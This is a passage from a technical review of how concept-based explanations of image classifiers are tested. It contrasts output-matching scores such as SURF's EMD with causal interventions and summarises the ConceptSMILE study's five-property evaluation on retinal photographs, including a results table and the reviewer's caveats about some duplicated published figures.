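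Defenders of output comparison can reply that an explanation that doesn't reproduce the network's output has failed, whatever an intervention might show. If its reasons don't lead to that output, some are missing or have the wrong weight. The comparison is also repeatable and doesn't depend on whether removed content is replaced with grey patches, zeros or averages.

This reply is right when the error is large, provided the surrogate uses the explanation as its designers intended. A high EMD can then rule out the explanation as an account of how the network reached its output. The reply fails when the error is small, because a low EMD does not rule out any of the explanations that produce the same output.

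The two kinds of test can be combined. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to make versions of an image with and without a concept, and observing how the prediction changes. A tester could run SURF on both versions. Suppose an image generator replaces the car's wheels with plausible bodywork, and the network's car logit falls from 5.5 to 2.5. There are several possible outcomes:

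- The wheel score falls from 3 to 0, and the explanation's car logit falls by 3 as well. The concept's name and importance have both passed the test.
- The wheel score stays at 3. The concept probably responds to something other than wheels, so its name is wrong.
- The wheel score falls to 0, but the explanation's car logit falls by only 1. The importance of wheel is too low, or other concepts changed when they shouldn't have.

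An ordinary SURF test can't distinguish these cases. The generated image might still contain unintended changes, so this approach would reduce the problems of deletion without removing them.

### Testing several properties separately

*ConceptSMILE* (July 2026) holds that no single number can establish that a concept explanation is trustworthy. It measures five properties, and its results for photographs of the retina show how widely the scores can differ.

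It tests three concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc) on 40 images from four public datasets. The concept scores come from MedSAM, which marks out regions in medical images, and from a vision-language model that answers a fixed question about each concept. The procedure divides an image into about seven regions, blacks out 50 different combinations of them and records how much each concept score changes. A surrogate made of many small decision trees then learns to predict the change from which regions were blacked out.

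Wasserstein distance enters at this last step, but it has a different job from the one EMD has in SURF. *ConceptSMILE* computes an embedding of the original image and of each altered one, measures the distance $d$ between them, and gives the altered image the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. An altered image at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. The surrogate therefore pays most attention to images close to the original. The distance compares inputs, and it never compares the surrogate's output with the model's. The choice still affects the results. For MedSAM, using Wasserstein distance instead of cosine distance raised the surrogate's average $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.85, while for the vision-language model it made almost no difference.

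The five properties are as follows:

- Attribution accuracy is how well the regions that matter to a concept score match the clinically relevant ones.
- Fidelity is how well the surrogate predicts the changes in the concept score.
- Faithfulness, in a narrower sense than elsewhere, is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence the masks cover and how much its score changes.
- Stability is how much of the explanation survives when someone adds a date or a logo to the image.
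- Consistency is how little the explanation varies when the procedure runs again on the same image.

The table shows four of these properties for some of the concepts, with cosine weighting. HRF and IDRiD are two of the datasets. Guessing would achieve an attribution score of 0.5, and the best possible value in every column is 1.

| Concept | Attribution | Fidelity | Faithfulness | Stability (date) |
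|---|---|---|---|---|
| lesion (MedSAM, HRF) | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| optic disc (MedSAM, HRF) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| vessels (language model, IDRiD) | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| lesion (language model, IDRiD) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

SURF compares a surrogate with the system it stands for, so it comes closest to measuring fidelity, while a causal test comes closest to measuring faithfulness. The two measures rank the concepts in opposite orders in both pairs of rows. MedSAM's lesion score also responded clearly when evidence for lesions was lost, even though its attribution score was worse than guessing.

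For blood vessels, a correlation of 0.71 implies that a straight line could account for about half of the variation in how much the vessel score changed, but the surrogate accounted for only a fifth. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the correlation ignores whether the score went up or down. Still, the low fidelity looks more like a weakness of the surrogate than of the concept. The vessels also extend across much of the retina, so the high correlation may partly reflect how much of the image the masks covered.

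Some of the published figures need checking. On HRF, the vision-language model's attribution accuracy and F1 scores match, to four decimal places, the $R^2$ and weighted $R^2$ values reported for its fidelity on another dataset, APTOS. Its attribution scores on APTOS also repeat fidelity values. The rows in the table above don't have this problem.

*ConceptSMILE* acknowledges that its tests don't prove causation and that blacking out regions can create unrealistic images. It audits only the concept scores and includes no network that makes a diagnosis, so a good result for blood vessels wouldn't show that any diagnosis depended on the vessels. No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show whether these explanations would help an ophthalmologist catch more of a system's errors.
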